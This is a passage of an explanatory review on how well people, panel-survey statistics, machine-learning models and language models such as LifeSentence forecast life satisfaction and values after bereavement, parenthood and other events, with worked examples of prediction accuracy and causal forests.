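The German panel does include a question about one life goal, having a partner. Replication Index reports that only 185 of 8,451 people rated this unimportant in 2008, 2012 and 2016, and that 37 of them were widowed. Some of the 37 may have stopped wanting a partner after losing one. Others may never have cared much, or may have given low ratings because they no longer expected to meet anyone. A researcher could begin to separate these explanations by checking how they rated the goal while their spouses were alive.

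A proper test would need a values questionnaire from before the death and a comparison group of married people of the same age.

### Predicting who will go on grieving

Galatzer-Levy and Bonanno say that usually 10% to 15% of bereaved people suffer prolonged grief, a sharp rise in symptoms that doesn't ease for many years. Doctors would like to identify these people in advance.

Some warning signs are practical. In Mancini and colleagues' analysis, the resilient group was older and had lost less income than the group that fell sharply. *Trajectories of resilience among widows* found that the partners of widows who stayed resilient had needed somewhat less care in their last months than the partners of widows who stayed vulnerable. Surprisingly, whether a widow's condition changed between the two interviews had almost nothing to do with how unexpected the death was.

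Psychological resilience, measured as a trait, separated the resilient and vulnerable widows far more strongly, by about two standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because asking a struggling widow how well she copes with adversity partly measures how much she is struggling. Claude Pepper Center's *Associations between pre-widowhood psychological resilience and subsequent depressive symptom recovery* describes a study that avoided this problem by measuring resilience before the spouse died. More resilient people recovered better from depressive symptoms after the loss.

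*Types of Adversity, Perceived Stressfulness and Resilience in Older Men and Women* (2026) reports that older women rated the death of a close relative as the most stressful kind of adversity, while older men rated it second, after a relative's illness. Type of adversity, age, socioeconomic position and physical functioning together explained only 11% of the variance in how stressful men found their experiences and 8% among women.

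The best predictor may be how a person does in the first year. In the 2003 German study, the size of someone's initial fall correlated at 0.77 with their long-term change. This correlation exaggerates how predictable people are because both changes are measured from the same baseline, so a few unusually good years before the death would make both falls look large. Still, it suggests that someone should check on Ruth several months after the funeral, even if she seemed to be coping well beforehand.

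These are all associations within the samples studied. To plan care, a hospice needs to know how often a model's predictions are right for people whose data weren't used to build it. Prolonged grief is uncommon enough that it's hard to predict accurately. Suppose 120 of 1,000 bereaved people will develop it, and a hypothetical questionnaire flags 70% of them but also 30% of the others. It would flag 84 people who develop prolonged grief and 264 who don't, so only 24% of its warnings would be right.

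That would be good enough for deciding whom a nurse should phone first, since a needless call does little harm, but not for telling Ruth that she is unlikely to recover. The questionnaire would also miss 36 of the 120, so the hospice would still need to make it easy for anyone to ask for help later.

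## How well people forecast their own future satisfaction and values

Ruth can guess for herself how satisfied she will be at 72, so a model is useful to her only if it predicts better than she does. Psychologists have studied such guesses for decades and call them affective forecasting, which means predicting one's own future feelings. Most of their experiments cover moods over a few days or weeks. Far fewer studies have checked how well people predict their life satisfaction years ahead, or their values.

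### Forecasts checked five years later

Every year from 1991 to 2004, the German panel asked its members to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they were with their lives and how they thought they would feel in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2019) uses these answers to study six events, comparing the forecast each person made in the first interview after the event with their satisfaction five to six years after the event.

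Newly widowed people expected their satisfaction to average 5.80 in five years' time, and the actual average five years after the death was 6.84. This gap does not isolate the effect of bereavement, because even while their spouses were alive, these people had expected their satisfaction to decline, as older people often do. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore measured how much people's forecasts and their actual satisfaction each changed from their levels more than three years before the event. The last column of the table gives the difference between these two changes, so a negative number means that people were too pessimistic. Brackets mark estimates that could easily be due to chance.

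| Event | Actual change in the first year | Change forecast for five years later | Actual change after five to six years | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | −1.241 | −0.617 | (+0.017) | −0.634 |
| Disability | −0.648 | −0.491 | −0.291 | −0.200 |
| Unemployment | −0.818 | −0.375 | −0.161 | −0.214 |
| Marriage | +0.345 | +0.202 | (+0.069) | +0.134 |
| Separation | −0.598 | (+0.045) | (−0.001) | (+0.046) |
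| Divorce | −0.266 | (+0.104) | (−0.035) | (+0.139) |

Widowed people expected to regain about half of the satisfaction they had lost, but on average they regained all of it. People who became disabled or unemployed also recovered more than they expected, though not completely. Newlyweds expected to keep more of their extra satisfaction than they did. People who had separated or divorced were roughly right on average, but the estimates for this group are imprecise.

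The errors for disability and marriage are borderline significant, and the marriage error shrank by about two-thirds when the analysis included only people who gave both a forecast and a rating five years later. The evidence for the widowhood error is much stronger, although the size of the error depends on how fully people recover. In Doré and Bolger's analysis of the same panel, widowed people levelled off about a quarter of a point below where they had started. If that estimate is more accurate, the forecasts were too low by closer to 0.4 points than 0.6.

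People seem to have underestimated how much they would adapt to widowhood or disability, even when their circumstances stayed the same. A widow may expect to be alone for good and then meet someone, but people who stayed widowed for at least five years made almost the same error, 0.627 points. People whose disability lasted were too pessimistic by 0.323 points. The few people who remained unemployed for five years didn't adapt, and if anything their forecasts were too optimistic.

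Odermatt and Stutzer also tested other explanations for these errors. The error was even larger, at 0.494 points, among 358 people who lost their jobs because a workplace closed, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because gloomy people are more likely to lose their jobs. People who filled in the questionnaire alone made errors of about the same size, so widows' discomfort at telling an interviewer that they will be fine in five years probably isn't the explanation either.

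These forecasts are limited evidence about choices because everyone made them after the event, up to a year into widowhood, disability or marriage. Anna would have to predict life with a child before having one, and the study includes neither births nor moves abroad. Her forecast could be less accurate than these, because she would have to imagine the first year as well as the adaptation, or more accurate, because she wouldn't be making it in the middle of an upheaval. Healthy people who imagined life on dialysis were much too pessimistic, but they had no decision to make and little reason to think hard about it.

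### Simple rules as competitors

Ruth can't tell from an average error how far off her own guess is likely to be. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, provide a better measure of individual accuracy, using survey data from 2,390 Americans interviewed three times, about nine years apart. At the second interview, when they were 55 on average, people rated their current lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years.

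People's predictions of their satisfaction correlated at 0.36 with the ratings they gave nine years later. Their current ratings when they made the predictions correlated with those later ratings at 0.52. Even the ratings from the first interview, 18 years before the last, did better than the predictions, at 0.45. A researcher who assumed that the most satisfied people would stay the most satisfied would therefore have ranked people's later satisfaction more accurately than their own predictions did.

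The forecasts also barely improved on predictions made from current ratings alone. The published correlations imply that current satisfaction explains 27.0% of the variance in later satisfaction, and that adding the forecast raises this to 27.4%. The gain was small partly because younger people were too optimistic and older people too pessimistic. Taking age into account helps a little, but the forecast still adds less than one percentage point.

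Beating people's own forecasts is therefore a weak test of a model. The model should also have to predict future satisfaction more accurately than a single survey question about current satisfaction does.

That rule works poorly just after a major event, when current satisfaction is unusually low or high. A second rule, that people return to their usual level, would have been almost exactly right on average for the widowed Germans. After unemployment, it would have been slightly better than people's own forecasts, with an error of 0.161 points instead of 0.214. After disability, people's own forecasts were slightly closer on average. They were too pessimistic by 0.200 points, while this second rule would have been too optimistic by 0.291.

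### Why people expect events to matter so much

The widowed people's pessimism and the newly-weds' optimism are both examples of impact bias, the tendency to exaggerate how much an event will matter and for how long. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* reports that people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for impact bias.

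One reason people mispredict their feelings is focalism, which is essentially the focusing illusion from the California study. People think about the event and forget everything else that will be happening. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes research by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and others on college football fans, who overestimated how much a win or loss would affect their happiness and how much they would think about the game. When fans first wrote down how they would spend the following days, including classes and meals with friends, their forecasts became more moderate but were still too extreme. Across three studies in that research, forecasts overshot by 0.71 to 1.10 standard deviations.

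Another proposed cause is immune neglect. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in 1998 that people have a "psychological immune system", a set of ways of coming to terms with bad news, and don't account for it when they predict how they will feel. In one of their experiments, some participants read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full story. Others read the full story, answered a few questions about the writing, and reported feeling much less bad than the first group had predicted.

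*Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment with more groups. Forecasters expected their bad feeling to reach 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who reported their feelings straight after the story averaged 4.33, which wasn't significantly lower. Those who first answered questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The feeling faded much faster than forecasters expected. But two minutes is a short time to come to terms with anything, so distraction may explain the result better than coping.

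People may also project their present feelings or tastes onto the future. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) split 170 adults into two groups. One group named their current favourite band and said how much they would pay today to see it in ten years. The other named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it that week. The first group offered more, apparently without allowing for the chance that their tastes would change again.

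Odermatt and Stutzer quantified projection as the share of each change in satisfaction that people failed to foresee. A share of 0 means that someone predicted the whole change, and 1 means that they expected to feel exactly as they did at the time. The share was 0.50 for widowhood, 0.56 for disability, 0.33 for unemployment and 0.48 for marriage. Projection could produce these figures, but so could focalism or immune neglect. A widow who can't imagine feeling better may be assuming that grief will always feel as it does now (projection), preoccupied with the death (focalism), or unaware of how well she will cope (immune neglect).

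### How much of the bias comes from the question

Levine and colleagues argue that the usual experimental method makes people look worse at forecasting than they are. Researchers typically ask participants to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days later. Later, the researchers ask participants how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. If participants understand the first question as asking how they will feel about the event, they are answering a different question from the second.

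To test this, the researchers questioned 394 students who supported Barack Obama or John McCain, first three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election and again one to three days after it. Students made practically the same predictions whether asked about their happiness in general or about the result. Those who later rated their general happiness seemed to have badly overestimated how strongly they would feel, especially the McCain supporters, whose predictions were 1.44 standard deviations too gloomy. Those who later rated their happiness about Obama's victory had been nearly right. Predictions correlated at 0.89 with feelings about the result, but at only 0.30 with general happiness.

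In a second study, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election. In a third study, on exam grades, forecasts of general happiness were off by 1.94 points on a nine-point scale among students who did worse than they had expected and were asked with the usual wording. Adding two questions that made the meaning clear cut this error by about two-thirds, to 0.63 points.

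Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies of how well people predict their feelings. When researchers asked people how they felt in general some time after an event, people had overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.80 standard deviations on average. When researchers asked how people felt about the event itself, the average overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations after a delay and practically zero immediately after the event.

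In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert argue that this analysis left out studies that contradicted its conclusion, misclassified others, and lumped together conditions designed to have opposite effects. According to Levine and colleagues, Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised the estimate of how much people overestimate their feelings about an event from 0.37 to 0.53 after a delay, and from zero to 0.50 immediately afterwards. Much of the dispute is about how to code the studies. For example, Wilson and Gilbert would count feelings reported two minutes after reading about a child's death as immediate, because they think the reader is still thinking about the death. Levine and colleagues ran a version of the experiment to show that two minutes makes a difference.

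The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much events will affect their feelings in general, and that forecast matters most to someone choosing how to live. For example, Anna may correctly predict that she would be thrilled whenever she thought about her baby, but still overestimate how cheerful she would be on a typical afternoon.

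The wording problem is also less serious for the German results than for the laboratory ones. Respondents in the panel answered questions about their satisfaction with life as a whole, without first being asked to imagine an event. In some years, a question about changes in the family came just before the satisfaction questions. Odermatt and Stutzer found that this made no significant difference to the forecasts, though newly widowed people would probably have had their loss in mind anyway.

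### Predicting one's own values

Quoidbach and colleagues also ran the best-known study of how people forecast their values. They recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a television show, and asked them to rate the importance of Schwartz's ten values. Half then rated the values again as they thought they would in ten years, and the other half as they would have ten years earlier. The researchers compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older, for example 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds.

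At every age, people expected to change less over the next decade than people ten years older remembered changing over the past one. The gap was smaller among older people but still present among those over 50. The researchers call this the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to think they have become who they will always be. Their statistical measure of the gap was larger for values (0.46) than for personality (0.14) or preferences such as favourite food and music (0.19).

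A weakness of the study by Quoidbach and colleagues is that it didn't compare people's predictions with how those same people actually changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, criticizes the study for relying on people's memories of themselves. If 28-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 18, the 18-year-olds' predictions may have been right. Quoidbach and colleagues did compare their personality results with a survey that measured 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The two measurements agreed at 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In their own study, remembered and current personality agreed at 0.51, and predicted and current personality at 0.65, so people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.

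This check doesn't cover values, and it has a flaw even for personality. When people answer a questionnaire twice, ten years apart, their answers differ partly because of noise, whereas people who describe their present and future selves in one sitting can easily keep their answers consistent. Measured change will therefore be larger than predicted change even if the predictions are perfect. In the Dutch panel, values correlated at only 0.53 after one year.

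The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that people can expect to change without being able to say how, as Berreby reported at the time in his Big Think column. Suppose Anna thinks her rating for security is as likely to rise by a point over the next decade as to fall by a point. If she has to give one number, her present rating is the sensible choice. Her predicted change is zero, even though she is sure that she will change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would. These people also expected less change than others remembered, but the question wasn't about values.

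In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) questioned 155 American college students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, in May and September. Both groups rated the same ten values and their own personality traits each time. They predicted their later ratings at the start and tried to recall their earlier ones at the end. The graduating students also took a knowledge quiz.

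Across all these measures, predicted change was 0.72 standard deviations smaller than measured change. Remembered change was also smaller, by 0.51, so these students weren't exaggerating how much they had changed. Noise again inflates both gaps, because measured change compares answers from two sittings, while predicted and remembered change each compare answers from one. Comparing predictions directly with memories avoids this problem, and that gap was much smaller, at 0.18.

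Molouki and colleagues also found that people predicted improvements better than declines. About as many students declined on these measures as improved, but few expected to decline. This finding is hard to interpret for values. The researchers counted a higher rating on almost any value as an improvement because another group of people had said they would be pleased by it. But if Anna rates all ten values one point higher, her priorities have not changed. She wants to know whether security will become more important to her than adventure, and an average across all her values can't show that.

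The evidence on whether people also underestimate changes in their life satisfaction is mixed. Harris and Busseri found that 35.9% of their American sample expected too little change, 26.4% expected too much and 37.7% were accurate. They emphasise that most people didn't expect too little change, and that average satisfaction hardly moved in 18 years. Quoidbach and colleagues (2020) replied, correctly, that averages hide individual change. Among people who misjudged the amount of change, expecting too little was more common than expecting too much, but this pattern is much weaker than the phrase "end of history" suggests.

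None of these studies asked people, before a birth, disability, emigration or bereavement, to predict what their values would be afterward. The graduating students are the closest case, but four months is a short time, and most people expect graduation to change their circumstances more than their principles. There is currently almost no human benchmark for forecasting values after a major event.

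### Asking someone who has been there

If people are poor at imagining their futures, they could instead ask someone already in a similar situation. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with undergraduates who were about to have a five-minute speed date or receive an evaluation from a peer. Students who knew only how another undergraduate had reacted to the event predicted their own reactions more accurately than students who had information about the event itself.

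Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports that relying on someone else's experience makes a person 30 to 60 percent more likely to predict correctly. The speed-dating result comes from only 25 people and the evaluation result from 88, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Participants and outside judges had both expected information about the event to be more useful than another person's experience of it.

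This is encouraging for statistical forecasts. One stranger's reaction depends partly on that person's quirks, but averaging hundreds of reactions removes most of their effect. A model can also give more weight to people who resemble the person asking. This approach should work well for speed dates because everyone has nearly the same experience, people's tastes overlap, and a five-minute conversation doesn't change anyone's priorities.

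Having a child differs in all of these respects. One mother may have a partner who cut his hours and a baby who sleeps, while another has neither. A rating of a date measures the date, but a mother's rating of her life doesn't measure the effect of motherhood. If Anna's friend rates her life at 8 out of 10 as a mother, she may have rated it at 8 before she had a child. Like most parents, the friend was also probably keener on children than Anna is.

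A large panel study can reduce these problems because it includes many kinds of parents and records their satisfaction before the birth. But it can do little about the possibility that parents judge their lives by values they acquired when they became parents. People who have a colostomy and people who used to have one valued life with it very differently, though both groups had experienced it. Anna's friend may report her satisfaction honestly and accurately and still be describing a life that Anna would enjoy only after becoming more like her friend. Philosophers disagree about whether such a report should count in Anna's decision.

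Reports about smaller parts of parenthood are easier to use. A friend can tell Anna what it is like to wake every two hours for a month, or to return to work when the baby is one. These experiences are more like the speed date, and Anna could collect several accounts of each.

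## Models trained on surveys and life histories

A panel survey records the lives of tens of thousands of people, and researchers have tried for years to predict outcomes from such records. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 research teams received the same data on American families, covering a child's life from birth to age 9. The teams had to predict outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction, while the organisers kept the answers hidden. Even the best machine-learning models predicted poorly and did only slightly better than a simple model with a few variables.

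Life2vec (2024) represents a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model represents a sentence as a sequence of words. It was trained from scratch on registry data covering six million Danes, and the sequences helped to predict deaths and some other outcomes. Most survey panels follow only tens of thousands of people, which is too few to train this kind of model from scratch.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by starting with a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Such a model already associates an apprenticeship with a vocational certificate, so it only has to learn from the panel how such things follow one another in people's lives.

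### How LifeSentence works

The researchers built and tested the model in four steps:

1. They selected 65,606 people from the German panel who had at least ten recorded events.
2. They wrote each life out as lines of text. One line might record that someone started full-time work as a mechanical engineer at 24, in 1972. There are 20 types of event, including births, marriages, diagnoses, widowhood and death. Other lines give the person's income, job prestige, life satisfaction and satisfaction with health in a particular year.
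3. They fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on 80% of these people, which means that they trained it further on this narrower material. The 18 training tasks included predicting the next event, predicting the rest of a life, and putting shuffled events in order.
4. They tested it on the other 13,121 people by giving it each history up to some point and comparing its output with what happened next.

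LifeSentence predicted the next type of event correctly in 61.6% of cases. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, was correct in 58.2%. LifeSentence's advantage was much larger when the models had to predict both the event and the person's age, with 35.3% of cases correct compared with 15.0% for XGBoost. Liu and colleagues define a correct age in one place as a match after rounding, and in another as a prediction within one year.

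### What counts as a correct prediction

The 61.6% covers some events that are much easier to predict than others. The panel records the start and end of each job, training course and period of military service, so the next event is often the end of something that has already begun. The researchers also assigned an easily predicted retirement at 67 to everyone with no record of early retirement.

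Deaths were much harder to predict. When the next event was a death, LifeSentence predicted it 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for XGBoost. LifeSentence's wrong predictions in these cases were nearly always diagnoses. Divorces were difficult for every model.

Another test showed that some events are hard to infer from the rest of a person's life. The researchers deleted one event from a person's history and had the model predict which type was missing. It identified 74% of the missing births, but only 27% of the diagnoses and 25% of the cases of widowhood. Births may have been easier because the records number each child, so a second child with no first indicates a missing birth. The 20 event types don't include emigration.

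Accuracy also falls as the forecast gets longer. Across the next three events, LifeSentence got both the event and the age right only 20.0% of the time. When the researchers specified the type of event and had the model predict only when it would next happen, its predictions were off by an average of 4.23 years. If Anna has a child at 33, a prediction of 37 would have about the average error.

The researchers scored predictions of the rest of a person's record, an average of 23 years, by the overlap between the predicted and actual types of event. If a model predicts a job change, a marriage and a birth, and the person actually has a job change, a birth, a diagnosis and a divorce, two of the five types appear on both lists, so the overlap is 0.4. LifeSentence scored 0.627 on average, compared with 0.528 for the best of the other models. This measure ignores timing and repetition, so one child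 counts the same as four. When repeated events were counted, LifeSentence's score fell to 0.437.

The test also held out people rather than years, so the training and test groups lived through the same decades, recessions and family policies in the same country. Anna's next ten years begin after the data end in 2020. If childcare or working hours have changed since then, the old sequences may fit her less well, and the test can't show by how much.

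LifeSentence also doesn't provide calibrated probabilities. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. LifeSentence produces a single future with no probability attached, so if that future includes a child at 33, Anna can't tell whether this is nearly certain or only slightly more likely than several alternatives. Turning the output into a talking avatar of Anna at 45 would make it more vivid but no more certain. Liu and colleagues say the model needs a way to measure uncertainty before anyone applies it to individuals.

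### Reconstructing satisfaction after the fact

The researchers also trained LifeSentence to estimate people's yearly income and life satisfaction from their life events. Its estimates of life satisfaction fell after a diagnosis, as people's real ratings did, but were too high throughout. For births, the researchers plot income but not life satisfaction. Women's estimated income dropped sharply after a birth and recovered slowly over the next decade, while men's kept rising.

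The model receives the whole history of events, including later ones, so these curves aren't forecasts. When it estimates someone's satisfaction in 2005, it can use the fact that they divorced in 2008. The curves are also averages over many people, so they could match the real averages even if the estimates for most individuals were badly wrong.

The training data already contained the pattern in mothers' incomes, although Liu and colleagues emphasise that nobody gave the model a rule about it. They acknowledge that some of the pattern may come from stereotypes in the text used to train the original language model.

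LifeSentence can therefore help with the first of Anna's four predictions, which events will happen. It reconstructs satisfaction but hasn't been shown to forecast it. Its data don't record whether people would make the same choices again. They also don't measure values, so forecasting values would require a different panel.

### Predicting who is satisfied

Other researchers have tried to predict life satisfaction directly. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Their models predicted each person's rating of their life from that person's other answers in the same survey. The researchers trained each model on 80% of the respondents and tested it on the rest.

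The researchers first used a standard set of facts, such as age, health, income, marital status and employment. They then used about 450 variables in Germany and Britain and 67 in the United States, which was nearly everything in the survey except direct measures of well-being and mental health. The table shows R squared, the share of the variance explained, for ordinary linear regression and for gradient boosting, their most accurate machine-learning method. Gradient boosting builds a series of decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

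| Country | Standard facts, linear | Standard facts, boosting | All variables, linear | All variables, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.284 | 0.318 |
| Britain | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.215 | 0.243 |
| United States | 0.122 | 0.140 | 0.270 | 0.280 |

Asking more questions improved predictions far more than using a better algorithm did. Even the best result, 0.318, reduces the typical error by only about 17% compared with guessing the average for everyone.

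People's ratings vary with their mood and other passing influences, so no model could reach an R squared of 1. When people answer the life satisfaction question twice, their answers correlate at about 0.59, which Oparina and colleagues take as the upper limit for any model's R squared. Their best model reaches a little over half of that limit.

In Harris and Busseri's American survey, a single rating of current satisfaction explained 27% of the variance in ratings nine years later. That seems about as accurate as predicting someone's current satisfaction from hundreds of facts about their life. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples, but it suggests that a model for Anna should start with her current satisfaction rating.

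In smaller studies, too, complicated algorithms add little. In *What Are the Most Important Predictors of Subjective Well-Being?*, Margolis, Elder and colleagues analysed data from 4,378 American adults, using a measure that combined life satisfaction with everyday feelings. None of their machine-learning models significantly outperformed a form of linear regression. In *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity* (2026), linear regression explained 12.9% of the variance in life satisfaction, while two methods that were more flexible each explained 10.7%. That test used only about 296 people, so the difference may be due to chance. Using the British Cohort Study, Tkatchenko (a member of Oparina's team) and others found that complicated algorithms brought no major improvement with a few variables, but some improvement with richer data.

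In *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures using machine learning*, a model with only the five best predictors explained 31.2% of the variance in students' life satisfaction, nearly as much as the 33.6% explained by a model with all 37.

Some studies report accuracy figures that look far better than these, but accuracy can be high simply because most people give the same answer. If 920 of 1,000 people are satisfied, a model that labels everyone as satisfied is 92% accurate but finds none of the 80 who aren't. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (Khan, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) classified people in a Danish survey with 93.8% accuracy, but its macro F1-score, which gives rare and common answers equal weight, was only 73%.

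Margolis and colleagues expected many interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, but found only weak ones. A linear model without interactions adds the same amount to everyone's predicted satisfaction for having a child. To forecast that Anna would gain more than her friend, a model has to include something about her that changes the effect. But the Margolis survey compared different people at one time, so it isn't a good test of how people respond to events.

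### Predicting who will change

A model can predict satisfaction well without predicting any change in it. Suppose four people rate their lives at 4, 6, 8 and 10 before an event, and at 5, 5, 9 and 9 afterwards. A model that predicts everyone will keep their old rating is off by one point each time, so its squared errors total 4. Guessing the later average of 7 for everyone gives a total of 16, so the model's R squared for later satisfaction is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. But its R squared for the changes is 0, because it predicts no change for anyone, which is the same as guessing the average change of zero.

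Real ratings also differ more between people than within one person over time. In *Predicting Intraindividual Change in Satisfaction with Life During COVID-19*, a small study of older Swiss adults, stable differences between people accounted for about 70% of the variance in repeated ratings. The remaining 30% included real change and noise.

*Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of Oparina and colleagues' study, pooled several years of the German and British panels. It separated each person's long-run average on every variable from how far that year's value was from the average, and gave the models both. For example, a model could use both how much Ruth usually earns and whether she earned less than usual this year.

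Nearly all of the most important variables were long-run averages. The one exception in both countries was whether health problems limited someone's activities, for which yearly departures from the average also mattered. Using both the averages and the departures, gradient boosting explained about 16% of the variance in satisfaction in Germany and 15% in Britain. The models were mostly identifying people who tend to be satisfied. Ruth can't use these R squared values to judge how accurately a model would predict her own change, because the models predicted the level of satisfaction, which varies mainly between people. For the same reason, the result doesn't prove that change is unpredictable.

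Chen, Zhang and Bian (2024) came closer to predicting change. They sorted older adults in China into four typical paths of life satisfaction and used machine learning to predict which path each person would follow. But they used the same family of statistical models as the disputed studies of resilience after bereavement, so the paths may depend on the models' assumptions. They also followed people through old age in general, rather than before and after a particular event.

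Studies that focus on events mostly test one characteristic at a time, and their results conflict. Agreeable people recovered more satisfaction after becoming disabled, but in a British panel covering childbirth, unemployment and widowhood, personality traits made no consistent difference to how people fared after stressful events. None of the models described so far used answers given before a birth, a disability, a move abroad or a bereavement to predict how much each person's satisfaction would change, and then checked the predictions on new people.

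### Language models in 64 countries

General-purpose language models can estimate someone's life satisfaction without any training on a survey. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four of these models on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. Each model estimated a person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10, based on a description that included their country, age, education, income, health and how free they felt.

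Linear regression was off by 1.37 points on average, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 by 1.57, and Gemma 3, the least accurate, by 1.80. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the survey's answers, while the language models had no such training. The language models are also fairly small and date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's much stronger models may do better.

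Errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. The models also did worse in poorer countries with less internet access, which contribute less of the models' training text. After adjustment for personal characteristics, actual life satisfaction in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models mostly estimated differences of no more than half a point in either direction. They missed the high satisfaction of Mexicans and Colombians and greatly overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

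Compared with the survey, the models also gave too little weight to income and freedom, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four gave too much weight to education. Income was more closely related to satisfaction in less developed countries than in richer ones, but the models gave it almost the same weight in both.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models relied on similarities in wording. To test this, they gave the models fake research papers that linked one absurd habit, such as listening to unicorn voices, to higher satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, to lower satisfaction. They then asked the models about people with habits whose descriptions fell between the two. Three models gave these people in-between ratings, although the papers hadn't mentioned their habits. That might be a sensible guess when there is no evidence,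 but it also shows how a model could produce a plausible forecast for an unfamiliar kind of life without any data about such lives.

The researchers also told one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied than people in most other regions. Its estimates for four African countries improved but remained too high, and its estimates for some countries elsewhere also changed.

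These errors would be a particular problem for people considering emigration. A model that treats Ethiopia and the Netherlands as nearly alike is of little use to an Ethiopian thinking of moving to the Netherlands. Even a model that was accurate for both countries would only estimate how satisfied people are now, not how moving would change someone.

### Why an accurate prediction may not show an effect

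Suppose the panel contains many women whose records look like Anna's. (The numbers here are invented.) Half of them are in secure relationships, which the survey didn't ask about, and would rate their lives at 7.8 with or without a child. The other half would rate theirs at 7.0 either way. If the women in secure relationships are the ones who have children, a model will predict 7.8 for mothers and 7.0 for childless women. Both predictions will prove accurate when tested on new people, even though having a child made no difference to any of these women's ratings.

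This is why it's risky to use LifeSentence to explore what-if questions, a use Liu and colleagues suggest. Anna could add a birth at 33 to her history and have the model generate the rest of her life. The result would resemble the lives of women who had a child at 33, including the effects of whatever led them to have one. Comparing it with a life generated without the birth would repeat the mistake in the invented example.

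A causal method instead tries to estimate the difference between the two outcomes for the same kind of person. Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, write this as

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Here Y(1) is a person's outcome if the event happens, Y(0) is their outcome if it doesn't, X is their recorded characteristics, and E means the average. So τ(x) is the average effect among people with characteristics x. If x is "31, employed, with a partner", τ(x) is the average effect for employed 31-year-old women with partners. It isn't the effect on Anna herself, which nobody can estimate.

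### How a causal forest works

A causal forest estimates τ(x) by searching for groups that an event affects differently. It first uses people's earlier characteristics to predict how likely they were to experience the event and what their outcome would be on average. It then subtracts these predictions from what actually happened and uses the differences to find the groups.

Suppose women like Anna have a 40% chance of having a child within three years, and their average life satisfaction at the end is 7.2. If having a child counts as 1 and staying childless as 0, the expected value is 0.4. A woman who has a child and rates her life at 7.5 is 0.6 above that value and 0.3 above the average satisfaction. A woman who stays childless and rates her life at 7.0 is 0.4 below the expected value and 0.2 below the average satisfaction. Dividing each woman's difference in satisfaction by her difference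 from the expected value gives 0.5 in both cases (0.3 ÷ 0.6 and −0.2 ÷ −0.4), which is the estimated effect of having a child.

The forest next splits people into the two groups between which this estimate differs most, for example those with and without a nursery place. It keeps splitting the groups to build a tree, then averages over many such trees. It uses some people's data to choose the splits and other people's data to estimate the effects, to avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones.

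Sverdrup and colleagues applied the method to 2,542 American soldiers who answered surveys shortly before and after serving in Afghanistan. Of the 1,000 who experienced high combat stress, 96 had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) afterwards, compared with 36 of the 1,542 who experienced low stress. After adjusting for 410 pre-deployment characteristics, the researchers estimated that high stress raised the rate of PTSD by 6.3 percentage points.

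They then trained a causal forest on 60% of the soldiers and used it to sort the other 40% into quarters by the predicted effect of high stress. High stress had almost no estimated effect on soldiers in the lowest quarter and a large one on those in the highest. The researchers estimated that keeping the 500 most vulnerable soldiers away from high stress would prevent about 90 cases. They would have to protect 1,300 randomly chosen soldiers to prevent as many.

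This comes closer than the satisfaction models to predicting how an event will change different people, and suggests that such predictions can be useful. But it only sorts people into broad groups, because the estimates for individual soldiers are very noisy. The outcome was a mental disorder, so the results provide little evidence about changes in satisfaction or values. The soldiers also reported their combat stress in the same survey as their symptoms. If those with PTSD remembered the fighting as worse than it was, the estimated effect would be too large.

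### What a causal forest assumes

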